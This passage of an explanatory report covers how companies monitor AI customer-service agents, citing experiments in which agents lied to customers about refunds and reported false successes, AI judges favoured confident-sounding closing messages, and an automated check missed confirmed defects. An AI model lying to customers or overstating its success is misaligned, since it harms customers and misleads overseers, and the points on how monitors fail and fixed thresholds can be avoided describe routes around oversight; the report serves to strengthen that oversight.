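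The AI judges rated cases as more complete when the agent's closing message sounded confident, whether or not the message was true. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored 83% on tasks it wasn't trained on. When they flagged the same number of cases, such programs found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since surpassed them, so current judges may do better.

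The refund reviewer probably succeeded because it compared specific statements with a specific rule, while Advani's judges had to form an overall impression. For claims about money, a company may not need a language model's opinion, because ordinary software can check whether the refund left the account.

### Choosing what to read

A reviewer who reads only complaints will probably miss many of the customers who believed an agent's lies. In the refund experiment, simulated customers started with different levels of trust in the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most readily, the lie rate stayed near 38% regardless of the customer's trust. Suspicious customers caught about 72% of the lies and trusting ones about 32%, although both could look up the policy. Real customers may behave differently.

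AI reviewers can make human reading more productive even if most of their flags are wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations contain a lie, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest conversations. People would then read 585 flagged conversations, about 15% of which contain a lie, compared with 1% in a random sample.

| | Contains a lie | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
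| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 85% of the flags are false alarms, so the company shouldn't penalize an agent or its supplier for a flag alone. But a person who reads the 585 flagged conversations will find up to 90 lies, while 585 conversations chosen at random would contain about six.

The company can also use the flags to estimate how common lying is, as long as people have measured the reviewer's errors:

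true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The reviewer catches 90% of lies (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of honest conversations (its specificity). At those rates, the flag rate of 5.85% implies that 1% of conversations actually contain a lie. To measure sensitivity and specificity, people must read some conversations that the reviewer did not flag. A random sample is also harder for an agent to avoid than a fixed rule, such as Wells Fargo's threshold of 50 altered phone numbers and email addresses.

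Human readers miss things too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people separately read 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and both flagged eight of the same conversations. For important cases, it makes sense to pay for a second reader.

At the same company, Lumivate, an automated check approved all 100 test conversations in a set where human readers confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the formula above can't recover the true rate, however well the company knows the reviewer's errors. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the AI reviewer had noted suspected bugs in 125, including orders that the agent mishandled when a customer tried to confirm them. Its scoring form had no category for most of these problems, so it filed nearly all of them under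 "brand voice". The final check didn't use the form, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke one of a few fixed rules.

Zhang and colleagues were looking for defects in general, and few of those defects were lies. A note about an invented discount would have disappeared in the same way. They recommend adding the missing categories and marking a conversation as failed if it has a serious note, so that someone has to open it.
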